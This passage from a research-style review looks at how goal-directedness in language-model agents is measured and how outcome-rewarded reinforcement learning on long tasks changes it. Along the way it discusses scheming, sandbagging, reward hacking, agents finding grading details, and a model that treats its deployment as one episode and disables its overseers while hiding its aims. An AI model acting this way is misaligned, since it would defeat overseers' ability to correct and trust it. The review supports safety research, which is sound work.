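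A model's GD score can therefore stay constant while the model becomes more capable of achieving its goals and its unused ability grows. In the third case, the gap between actual and full use of its ability has widened from 1.0 cm to 1.2 cm, so a better prompt or a little more training could produce a larger improvement than before. Reporting only the score would hide both changes, so it would be better to report all three averages.

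The example also shows that the measurements have to be precise. With three blocks, even someone who knew all the heights would average only 16.25 cm, 1.25 cm above chance. For a model that measures perfectly, an error of 0.1 cm in its average result would change the score by 0.08. Errors of that size could easily hide a small effect of training.

### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

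In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of one half, and the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. Another observer assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but may not be very good at getting it. For each level of success, this observer predicts the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. (Randomness in this sense is called entropy, hence the name.) The best-fitting prediction gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual choices is −0.50. The mouse's score is the improvement over random guessing, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for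 one choice between two options.

This measure would probably rise whenever training brought a model's choices closer to the best ones, whether the model had become more skilled or was trying harder. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with a cliff and found that the measure fell towards zero as they made the agent act randomly more often. Everitt and colleagues object that such measures don't separate goal-directedness from capability. Their objection is fair if the aim is to study motivation, but it matters less for a safety case, because a developer also needs to know when a model has become better at achieving goals through skill alone.

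The maximum score grows with the number of choices. Ten successive choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9, so a model could score higher just because testers gave it a longer task. Consistent failure also counts as evidence of a goal. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too, although its GD score would be negative. This could help testers notice a model that deliberately chose the worst option every time, but a model that sandbagged carefully would presumably fail less obviously.

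Another advantage is that the researchers don't have to know the goal. They can search a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour, which would be valuable for studying scheming, where the developer did not set the goal that matters. So far they have done this only in small grid worlds, and the calculation may be impractical for anything much larger. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes they consider, and may be misleadingly low if a system is strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure.

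### Traces of sparse rewards

A reward is sparse if only a few situations earn it, so an agent has to look far ahead to obtain it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose that a policy is goal-directed to the extent that it looks like a near-optimal way of pursuing such rewards. They consider different methods of producing policies, such as picking a policy at random, or picking a sparse reward at random and finding a policy that is good at earning it. Their measure is the probability that the more goal-directed method produces a given policy, divided by the probability that the less goal-directed method produces it.

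They estimate this ratio by training a classifier, a program that predicts which method produced a given policy. In toy problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed tended to stay in one state less often and keep more states within reach.

They then applied the idea to a language model, Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one version to predict a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each answer to a maths problem, and another to predict every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two versions by their internal activity. It also ranked versions trained on a different set of maths problems, rating those trained on one token as the sparsest, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all of them.

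A classifier of this kind might well give higher scores to models trained with outcome-based rewards, because those rewards are sparse. But it might only be detecting traces of that training. The measure partly assumes that such training increases goal-directedness, so researchers can't use it to find out how large the increase is. Predicting one token in an answer is also very different from working towards a distant reward. Of the measures here, this one seems the least suitable for estimating a rate.

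### Goal drift

The towers and the mouse are both weak tests of whether an agent keeps the same goal over a long period. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies this more directly by measuring *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Confusingly, the paper also abbreviates goal drift to GD, but a high drift score means that the agent kept to its goal poorly.

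Their agent manages investments for a fictional company. Its initial instructions might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter it can buy and sell stocks, and it receives news articles and emails that encourage it to pursue profit instead but never include an order to change its goal. The main drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. If the share drops from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

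Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions gave profit as the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the instructions stressed that profit was the agent's only goal, drift almost disappeared. In a harder test, the agent had to temporarily pursue the opposite goal as a means to its main goal, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it showed a slight tendency to keep its old investments. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Further experiments suggested, but did not establish, that agents drift largely because they copy the pattern of their own earlier actions.

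A high drift score, like a low goal-directedness score, may reflect a competing goal rather than a poor ability to pursue goals. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models.

Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed little drift in the harder test, the researchers advised against using that test to compare future models. Later results support this advice. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the investment task under pressure and found practically no drift over 30 quarters.

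Drift returned when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longest test that combined such a takeover with a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money to suit it, but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

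Menon and colleagues believe that the risks from deception and manipulation are limited for now because agents can't pursue goals consistently over long contexts. This is very close to the developer's safety argument, but Menon and colleagues' own results make it look shaky. The newer models drifted mainly when they had to continue from another model's history of bad decisions. A scheming model working alone would usually continue its own work, so this weakness might not hinder it much.

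Training on long tasks would probably reduce drift if the reward depended on keeping to the assigned goal. But the original test would not show further improvement, because the newer models' scores are already close to zero.

### Looking inside the model

All of these measures, except Xu and Rivera's experiments on language models, infer goal-directedness from behaviour. Arghal and colleagues also use evidence from inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can run, navigate grids with walls. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map it seemed to be using.

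The model chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest, so it seems less goal-directed on large grids if judged by behaviour alone. But on average, 57.9 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

A low score based on behaviour may therefore understate how goal-directed a model is. Better perception alone might let the model reach its goals more often, which would surprise a developer who had attributed its errors to a lack of persistence. Researchers could use a combined measure to try to distinguish gains in knowledge from gains in goal-directedness during training. The gain would be in knowledge if the map improved and the model followed it as faithfully as before, and in goal-directedness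 if the map stayed the same and the model followed it more faithfully.

The figure of 57.9 per cent needs some caution, because there are only four possible moves and some of the matches must be coincidences. The probes also recover only a rough map, and the model's moves agreed with the true grid more often than with the reconstructed one. In preliminary experiments, changing the internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model relies on the information the probes find. Training would also alter the internal activity, so researchers would have to fit new probes to each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) and show that they all worked equally well.

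Unlike the GD score, this method can reveal goal-directed behaviour that rests on false beliefs, but it can't detect every competing influence. In another test, the researchers placed a useless key in the grid, and the model collected it in 17 per cent of attempts. They suggest the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it, rather than a property of the system itself.

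One of their arguments concerns how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and may want it now or later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The same behaviour often fits several descriptions, and a measure of goal-directedness may give a different result for each.

Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that calculations accounting for this mutual influence soon become intractable. The problem applies to scheming because scheming always involves at least one other agent, the overseer.

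They also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a system, because different systems may pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (its internal settings) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason not to assume that a goal always takes the same form inside a network, but it is weak evidence about probes like Arghal and colleagues', which read the activity of a single model instead of comparing the raw weights of many.

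The argument about descriptions is weaker against the GD score than against attempts to discover an unknown goal. In the tower tests, the researchers choose the goal and state it in the prompt, so they don't have to infer it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that adjusting for capability could, in theory, solve some of the problems they raise. They also think such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

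A developer could therefore use a score to compare two checkpoints on the same test without claiming to have measured an intrinsic property. But a safety case has to infer how persistently a model would deceive an overseer from how persistently it works on block tasks, and the objection to that inference is strong. The stable order of the models across the tower tasks does not establish that a low score would carry over to a different goal, or to an environment with people in it.

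### What measuring a rate requires

To measure how fast goal-directedness rises, a developer needs at least two scores from tests that keep the tasks, prompts and any scaffold the same, so that the scores differ only because the model has changed. The tests of drift show how easily the setup can vary. Menon and colleagues used more explicit instructions than the earlier researchers, and they scored the agent's current investments instead of its cumulative decisions, so subtracting one paper's scores from the other's would not give a meaningful rate. Their finding that drift has almost vanished is still convincing, especially since GPT-4o mini continued to drift in their version.

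Even when the test stays fixed, testers have to rerun the subtasks for each checkpoint to update the estimate of capability. In the worked example, a tester who missed that full use had risen from 17.0 to 17.4 cm would calculate a score of 0.6 instead of 0.5 and report an increase in goal-directedness that never happened. Training the model on the test itself would also be unwise, because a higher score might then show only that the model had learned to measure blocks many times.

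The tasks must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. The best models were already close to a GD score of 1 in early 2025, so later models could not score much higher on the same tasks even if they became much more persistent. If scores went from 0.70 to 0.90 and then to 0.95, the increase would appear to slow down, perhaps only because the tasks had become too easy. *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), an earlier attempt to measure how well models pursue goals in negotiation and business, had the same problem, as GPT-4o already did very well on most of its tasks. Harder tasks would fix this, but the developer would have to run the older models on them too before comparing results.

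A rate such as "0.1 per month" is informative only if a rise of 0.1 means the same thing everywhere on the scale. This is the hardest condition to meet, and there is no reason to think it holds. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces a model's unused potential by a fifth, but a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 reduces it by two thirds.

The difference could be large in a long plan. If a model has to keep to its goal at each of 20 steps, and one lapse ruins the plan, a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will complete the plan about 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the completion rate is about 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 82 per cent. A small rise near the top of a scale could therefore matter more than a big one in the middle, and tests with a ceiling are least informative near the top. These figures can't be used to convert GD scores into risks, because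 a GD score is not the probability of success at a step.

The interim report raised similar questions about how to interpret the size of the differences between models and what score would make a model dangerously goal-directed. Nobody has answered either question for the GD score. An answer would require evidence from many models that connects scores with success at long, covert tasks. Until then, a developer can use the score to detect that a model has changed, but can't safely extrapolate from two scores to predict when the model will become dangerous. Time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, at least has units that anyone can understand and no fixed upper limit, though it does not separate effort from skill.

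## How rewarding outcomes on long tasks changes goal pursuit

Developers influence a model's goal-directedness only indirectly, by choosing the tasks and the rule for rewarding attempts. Whether the model becomes more persistent depends on what the successful attempts have in common.

### One training update

Training runs for dozens or hundreds of rounds, and each begins with several attempts at the same task. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding model eight attempts at each programming task. The attempts differ because the model picks its actions partly at random. The reward is based on the outcome, with 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for any other.

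The training then changes the model's settings to make the better attempts more likely. The basic rule for doing this, a policy gradient, is:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(τᵢ)

J is the expected reward, N the number of attempts, Rᵢ the reward for attempt i, and b a baseline such as the average reward. π(τᵢ) is the probability the model gives to everything it wrote and did in attempt i, and ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction of change in the model's settings that raises this probability fastest. Training moves the settings in that direction if the attempt's reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below. The logarithm of an attempt's probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its individual actions, so a single reward at the end changes the probability of every action in the attempt.

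Zhang and colleagues describe a popular version, group relative policy optimisation, that compares each attempt only with the others in its group. It replaces (Rᵢ − b) with an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

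The training procedure has no information about which actions caused a success. It strengthens a blunder in a successful attempt as much as the step that repaired it. Useful habits emerge only because they occur more often in successes than in failures, as in this invented case:

| Behaviour | Successes with it | Failures with it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a wrong edit early on | 2 | 6 | 0 |
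| Notices the wrong edit and corrects it | 2 | 0 | +3.46 |
| Rereads the file after editing | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
| Gives up after an error message | 0 | 4 | −2.31 |

The table applies when every action counts equally. Some versions divide by the length of the attempt, so each action in a long attempt counts for less.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Du and colleagues found that the model they used to screen tasks never solved 72.7 per cent of an unfiltered collection and always solved another 13.4 per cent, so they trained mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. As the trained model improved, it began to solve some of these tasks every time. Training on a fixed set of tasks therefore changes the model less and less, and a developer who wants further gains has to supply harder ones.

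Successes are especially scarce on long tasks. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a minor error in a long software project can invalidate the whole attempt. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 80 per cent of the time, only 9 in 100 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. At 95 per cent per step, 97 in 100 groups would contain both successes and failures. Training on long tasks may therefore barely change one model but greatly change a slightly more reliable successor. Developers can also ease the shortage by restarting attempts from intermediate points instead of from the beginning, as Liu and colleagues do.

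### Which habits the reward strengthens

A model can complete a short task without making a mistake, but on a long task it will almost certainly make one and need to notice and repair it. Suppose a model errs at 5 per cent of steps and any uncorrected error ruins the attempt. If it never corrects errors, it completes 86 per cent of three-step tasks and about 8 per cent of fifty-step tasks. Correcting four out of five errors raises those rates to 97 per cent and about 60 per cent. Because error correction increases reward much more on long tasks, longer episodes may select for it more strongly.

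Similar reasoning applies to checking finished work, trying another method when one fails, gathering information before acting, and returning to the task after a distraction. But when hundreds of actions share one reward, it takes many attempts to separate the useful actions from the incidental ones. Zhang and colleagues call this problem, known as credit assignment, largely unsolved. Long episodes therefore probably select for persistence more strongly than short ones do, but with more noise.

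Du and colleagues saw some of these habits grow over training. The share of attempts in which their model reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6 to 98.1 per cent. The model also examined 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5, and the average attempt grew from about 47 turns to 83. It was gathering more information before acting, which most models failed to do in the block-tower tests. Recovery changed much less. Among attempts in which a command failed, the share that eventually succeeded rose only from 63.9 to 66.8 per cent.

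In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong action, let the model continue, and found a bigger effect on recovery. On multi-turn coding tasks, the trained model then succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, against 22.9 per cent for the original. But when they compared single actions in ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better one less than half the time. Its advantage appeared after errors and late in an attempt. The two studies may disagree about recovery because many failed commands in ordinary work do little harm, while a planted error has to be undone.

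The choice of tasks can reverse the effect. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model with the same procedure on two sets of tasks in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. With one set, the model used self-correcting phrases 81 per cent more often and its tools 31 per cent more. With the other, self-correction fell by 59 per cent and attempts became shorter. The researchers measured the two runs on different tests, so the sizes of these changes are not directly comparable. The model in the second run had been getting stuck in loops of malformed commands, and training taught it to break out of them. Both runs improved results on new tasks. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of persistence, since a model that abandons a hopeless loop may be pursuing its goal better.

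Raoof and colleagues also report a result directly relevant to an argument from unfinished work. In the run that lengthened attempts, average reward on a test of real software bugs rose from 0.19 to 0.33, although the average among *completed* attempts fell. The trained model finished harder attempts that the original model had let run out of time.

### Imitation and preference training

Developers can also teach long tasks by imitation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of each next token that the expert wrote. The model learns the format of the task and the expert's path through it, but not what to do in a situation that no example matches. Imitation can still teach some habits for working on long tasks. Raoof and colleagues, for example, got better training sets by keeping the examples with more turns. But these examples show the expert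 recovering from the expert's own mistakes, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to deal with the mistakes it makes itself.

Preference training on single replies has a narrower objective, the expected score of one reply. In agentic reinforcement learning, the objective is the expected sum of rewards over all the steps:

J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, determines how much later rewards count. Under this objective, opening a file can be a good action even though it earns no immediate reward, because it makes later success more likely. Preference training on single replies gives the model no such reason to prepare for later actions.

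### Forces in the other direction

Developers pay for every action a model takes, and they can discourage long attempts in several ways, the simplest being a turn limit. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) cut off any attempt that reached the limit and gave it no reward. As they raised the limit, the success rate rose and then levelled off, while the cost kept growing. Their method sets the limit slightly above the number of turns within which 90 per cent of recent successful attempts finished. This leaves the model little room to persist for longer than its current tasks require, though the limit rises again if the model starts to solve longer tasks.

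Turn limits also affect test results. Zhu and colleagues gave a model and its trained version a quarter of the usual turns on coding tasks. The original model solved 42.8 per cent of the tasks in at least one of eight attempts, while the trained version solved 31.5 per cent. With the usual number of turns, the trained version solved more, 66.5 per cent against 56.8 per cent. A safety test with a tight turn limit could therefore miss most of the persistence that training had added. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit at random during training, the trained model's disadvantage under the tight limit disappeared, and it did just as well with the full number of turns.

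A penalty on each turn can have a stronger effect. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs whose correctness a computer could check, with a reward that shrank with every turn. The average number of turns fell from 3.86 to 3.14. The model mostly became better at its first attempt and rarely repaired failed programs. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead feed the results of a failed attempt back to the model and train it on the next attempt, which directly rewards retrying.

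A developer can also reward a model for stopping, for example when it correctly reports that a task is impossible or asks permission before continuing. Without this reward, the model loses nothing by trying another approach.

Further training sometimes undoes the gains. In the run that lengthened attempts, Raoof and colleagues saw the average reward peak near 0.51 and then fall to about 0.14, because the model explored for so long that around 80 per cent of attempts ran out of time. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games. The models often improved at first, but then their reasoning became repetitive and formulaic and their rewards fell. A developer therefore can't assume that goal-directedness rises steadily with training, and has to test the checkpoint it intends to use.

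Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, and most follow training on tasks with further training meant to make the model honest and harmless. How well either method restrains goal pursuit depends on what the earlier training produced.

### Three possible results

A model may succeed more often at long tasks because it has learned skills such as reading error messages or keeping useful notes. Its goal-directedness (GD) score need not change, as in the worked example with the towers. These skills still weaken a safety argument, because they would also help the model carry out a long covert plan if it ever formed one.

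The model may also have become more inclined to use its abilities for whatever goal it is given. Its goal-directedness score would then rise, even on tasks unlike those in training, and the developer would lose the evidence that the model does not hold an aim. Habits such as rereading files are weak evidence of this broader change, since a model could learn them only for coding tasks.

The most serious possibility is that the model acquires and pursues goals that nobody assigned it. Neither of the other changes implies this one. For example, an assistant could be very persistent and still have no aims beyond the current request.

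The reward does not distinguish between these possibilities, because a model could pass the same test under any of them. It also doesn't guarantee that the model reasons about its goal. Wang and colleagues found that when they rewarded only success, their models often adopted shallow strategies or wrote reasoning that did not match the state of the game. To find out which change has occurred, a developer has to test the model on unfamiliar goals and without a given goal.

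### Goals within and beyond the episode

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. An episode can be shorter than a conversation. If a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for admitting its mistakes, the work and the admission are different episodes. An episode can also span many conversations that contribute to one result and share the reward for it.

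Training credits an action only for its effect on rewards within the episode. If a model hides a file that would help another copy of itself next week, the action earns no reward and uses up a turn, so training slightly discourages it. Outcome-based reward therefore selects for goals within the episode, such as passing the tests or getting a high score, and does not directly reinforce goals beyond it.

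Rewarding outcomes on long tasks also does not reliably remove long-term aims. A model with such an aim might do its best in every episode because it expects good results to protect the aim from further training. It would then earn the same reward as a model that cares only about its score. Redwood Research suggests this is less likely because the model needs the extra reasoning that it should seek reward only as a means to something else. That reasoning may weaken or never develop if it never changes what the model does in training.

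Redwood Research thinks a model that wants only a high score in the current episode would be easier to catch. It has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, so if developers honestly offered it control over its own reward in a sealed environment, it might well accept. But if they then trained the model to refuse, they might only teach it to distrust such offers, or end up with a model whose goals are harder to detect.

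This reassurance weakens as episodes grow longer. A model that gets its reward after an hour's work has little to gain from a plan that takes a month. But if it treats its whole deployment as one episode, disabling its overseers could be the best way to get a high score, and it would have reason to hide its intentions for as long as a schemer would. Developers who lengthen training tasks therefore also extend the period over which a goal within the episode can motivate deception.

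### Consequentialists or unsurprising strategies

One argument holds that long-horizon training will produce consequentialists, systems that choose actions for their effects. In pre-training, the preceding text is fixed, so a model gets no credit for steering a text towards something easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for whatever it leads to. On a two-step task, much of an action's value may lie in the action itself, but on a task of two hundred steps, nearly all of its value comes from what it makes possible later. After training on enough varied tasks, the model might replace separate habits with a general pattern of doing whatever leads to success. It would then tend to seek access, resources and freedom from interruption too, because these help with almost any aim.

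According to this argument, the danger increases with the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks and the variety of problems they involve. A developer knows all three and could report them in a safety case.

The opposing argument is that the update shifts probability in small steps towards things the model has already done, rather than searching all possible plans for the one with the highest reward. Raoof and colleagues, for instance, used a rule that gave no further credit once an output's probability had moved by about 20 per cent in one round. A penalty for departing from the starting model further discourages large changes. A bizarre strategy that the original model would almost never try is therefore unlikely to take hold, however much reward it would earn. Training should instead make the model carry out familiar methods more reliably.

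Zhu and colleagues' measurements give each side some support. On tasks in a computer terminal, the trained model's individual actions were only slightly less probable under the original model than the original model's own actions. But the differences accumulated, and by the end of a successful attempt the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities had reached about 228, compared with 26 for the original model's own successes. (The ratio also covers the models' written reasoning, so it is not strictly comparable with the per-action measure.) The original model could plausibly have taken any one of the steps but was extremely unlikely to produce the whole sequence, so limiting how improbable each step can be does not prevent an improbable plan.

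Developers do not always apply the limits, either. Raoof and colleagues used no penalty for departing from the starting model. Once a model finds a shortcut that earns a reward, training reinforces the shortcut like any other rewarded behavior. Du and colleagues found agents uncovering information about how their work would be graded, so they restricted network access and hid the code's history.

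The argument from small steps is a good reason to expect goal pursuit to change gradually, which makes frequent testing worthwhile, but a weaker reason to expect the change to stop. Whether it stops depends largely on whether models learn separate habits or a general pattern, and some evidence on this comes from much simpler agents.

### Goals that survive later training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to navigate mazes. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then a second. The researchers trained 108 agents with different training histories this way, plus 190 more in mazes that sometimes contained a worthless distracting object.

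Brown and Young then placed each agent in 276 new kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded over 100 runs which object it reached first. Each agent's preferences were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training had determined how it should choose between two unfamiliar objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the pairs left out of the calculation.

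After the second stage of training, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even those the second goal did not share. A feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable to the agents and made it harder for them to learn to value new ones. Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could therefore change the agents' final preferences significantly, although overall, a model that ignored training order predicted their behaviour almost as well as one that accounted for it.

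Brown and Young explain the persistence with a simple mathematical model. Each training stage raises the value the agent places on the features of that stage's goal until the agent pursues the goal reliably, and then stops raising it. If an agent learns to seek blue diamonds and then trains in mazes that contain only red crosses, liking diamonds never reduces its reward, so the training doesn't correct the preference. If language models behave similarly, later alignment training would remove an earlier goal only if it included situations in which the model acted on that goal. Training in polite conversation might not remove a goal that the model pursues only during long technical work.

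The comparison has limits. The agents read images of tiny mazes, and Brown and Young used one design and one training algorithm and trained each agent only once. Every preference they measured concerned an object within the current episode, so the experiment did not test for goals that extend beyond it. The agents also had a single fixed goal in each stage, whereas a language model receives a different goal with almost every task. That variety could teach it to pursue whatever goal is in the prompt, which would raise its GD score without giving it any goal of its own. But in every task with outcome-based rewards, the work has to pass a check at the end. If repetition strengthens a goal in language models as it did in the maze agents, such training would most strengthen the goal of passing the check.

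## What changes when reinforcement learning is the difference

Brown and Young's maze agents did not use language. Researchers have also tracked language models through reinforcement learning, mostly in 2026, but they usually measured task success, cheating or misconduct. None set out to measure how quickly a model becomes more goal-directed.

### What each comparison can show

The weakest evidence comes from comparing finished models that companies trained in different ways. The eight models in the block-tower tests, for example, differed in size, age, maker and training data as well as in their reinforcement learning, so nobody can say which of these differences made one model more goal-directed than another.

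Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning removes most of these differences. The comparison can show whether and in which direction the model's behaviour changed. But with only two measurements, researchers can't distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump, or from a rise followed by a partial fall. To estimate a rate, they need to test several checkpoints from the same run.

Even then, something other than the suspected cause may be responsible. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models in coding environments where they could cheat, and tested whether they became misaligned in other ways. They also trained copies in the same environments with the loopholes closed. One of these copies also became slightly more misaligned, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated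 the effect of cheating. Few of the other experiments have a control of this kind. The "before" model has also usually had some reinforcement learning already, because researchers often start from a released model whose developer trained it this way.

Researchers usually measure training in steps, but one step used 512 attempts in an experiment with terminal tasks and 2,880 in another with everyday apps. The number of attempts is a better unit for a rate, although a long attempt gives the model more to learn from than a short one.

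### Persistence at the task

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which a model writes and runs code for dozens of turns. The model earned a reward of 1 if its work passed every test at the end and 0 otherwise. They then applied the same principles to software repair with another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, excluding any training task whose codebase also appeared in the final test.

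In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model to work in a computer terminal and tested it every ten steps. Their reward also came at the end of each attempt, but included partial credit for each test passed.

| Training run | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Attempts used in training | Points gained per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday apps, Pu and colleagues | 22.8 | 79.5 | 259,200 | 22 |
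| Software repair, Pu and colleagues | 31.3 | 47.9 | 266,240 | 6 |
| Terminal tasks, Yang and colleagues | 49.4 | 64.0 | 56,320 | 26 |

The tests and starting models differ, so these rates do not show which training method works best. But the gap between the first two rows is striking because the same researchers used nearly the same number of attempts in both. There is no single figure for how much reinforcement learning improves a model per attempt.

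The rate also depends on details that a safety case might not mention. Pu and colleagues repeated the AppWorld run six times, changing one main setting each time. After the same 90 steps, success ranged from 62.1 to 77.7 per cent, compared with 79.5 for the original. Splitting each batch of attempts between two updates, instead of using it all for one, lowered success the most. They ran each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Faulty software had a bigger effect than any of these changes. Similar runs levelled off near 47 per cent before the researchers stabilised their servers.

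One of the six repeats was run without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For about 70 steps it looked almost identical to the original, but then it stalled while the original kept improving. Measuring both rates at step 70 would have led to the same prediction for both runs.

The AppWorld results allow a rough guess at how much of the gain came from effort rather than skill, though none of these figures separates the two. With a higher turn limit, the original model solved 32.4 per cent of the tasks in an average attempt, and 58.9 per cent in at least one of four attempts. The trained model solved 83.2 per cent in an average attempt. Up to about half of the gain could therefore have come from reliably solving tasks that the model could already solve occasionally. The rest must have come from tasks that the original model failed four times in a row, though it might have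 solved some of them with more attempts. A developer who tested the original model once per task would have considerably underestimated what it could do.

Yang and colleagues' checkpoints improved unevenly. The success rate rose from 49.4 to 56.2 per cent in the first ten steps, then stayed between 55.1 and 57.3 per cent from step 20 to step 60. It reached 61.8 per cent at step 70 and 64.0 per cent at step 110. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because the test has only 89 tasks and repeated tests of a single checkpoint vary by about as much as the scores did between steps 20 and 60. Still, nearly half of the gain came in the first ten steps. The average training reward almost stopped rising after about 50 steps, well before the last improvements on the test, so a flat reward curve is poor evidence that a model has stopped changing.

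The number of turns per attempt is hard to interpret, as it was in Raoof and colleagues' runs. In Yang and colleagues' run, it rose from 10.4 to 20.7 and levelled off after step 60. But the reward for each test passed encourages a model to keep going, and in earlier experiments with a smaller model that reward had made attempts grow uncontrollably. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes training agents to do research, reports a rise from 14.3 to 21.7 tool calls over 25 steps. However, the training also raised the turn limit in stages, which lengthened attempts, and failed attempts used more calls than successful ones throughout training.

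In *CUA-Gym* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning made attempts at computer tasks 33 to 45 per cent shorter without reducing performance. The model had a fixed number of steps per task and learned to pack several actions into one. Attempts also became shorter in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run, even as success more than tripled.

The gains reported in *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) look more like a collection of skills than a general increase in persistence, which should also help with tasks unlike those in training. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on software repair, terminal work and office tasks. Its success rate rose from 12.0 to 51.3 per cent on one office test and from 40.5 to 52.4 per cent on a terminal test, but barely changed on software repair. On a test of adding new features to software, which the training had not covered, the share of checks it passed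 fell from 37.9 to 28.6 per cent, although the share of features it completed rose from 3 to 6 per cent. The share of checks passed recovered, to 39.9 per cent, only after the researchers added feature tasks to the training.

Yang and colleagues found broader gains, though still within terminal work. Reinforcement learning raised the average score, which included partial credit, from 23.6 to 27.9 on a separate set of very long tasks. It also raised the success rate on a set of hard tasks from 28.3 to 38.0 per cent.

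Neither Pu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues gave their models safety training afterwards, so we can't tell from their results whether the gains would survive it. The gains probably would, since a developer doesn't want to make its model worse at ordinary work.

### Exploiting the reward

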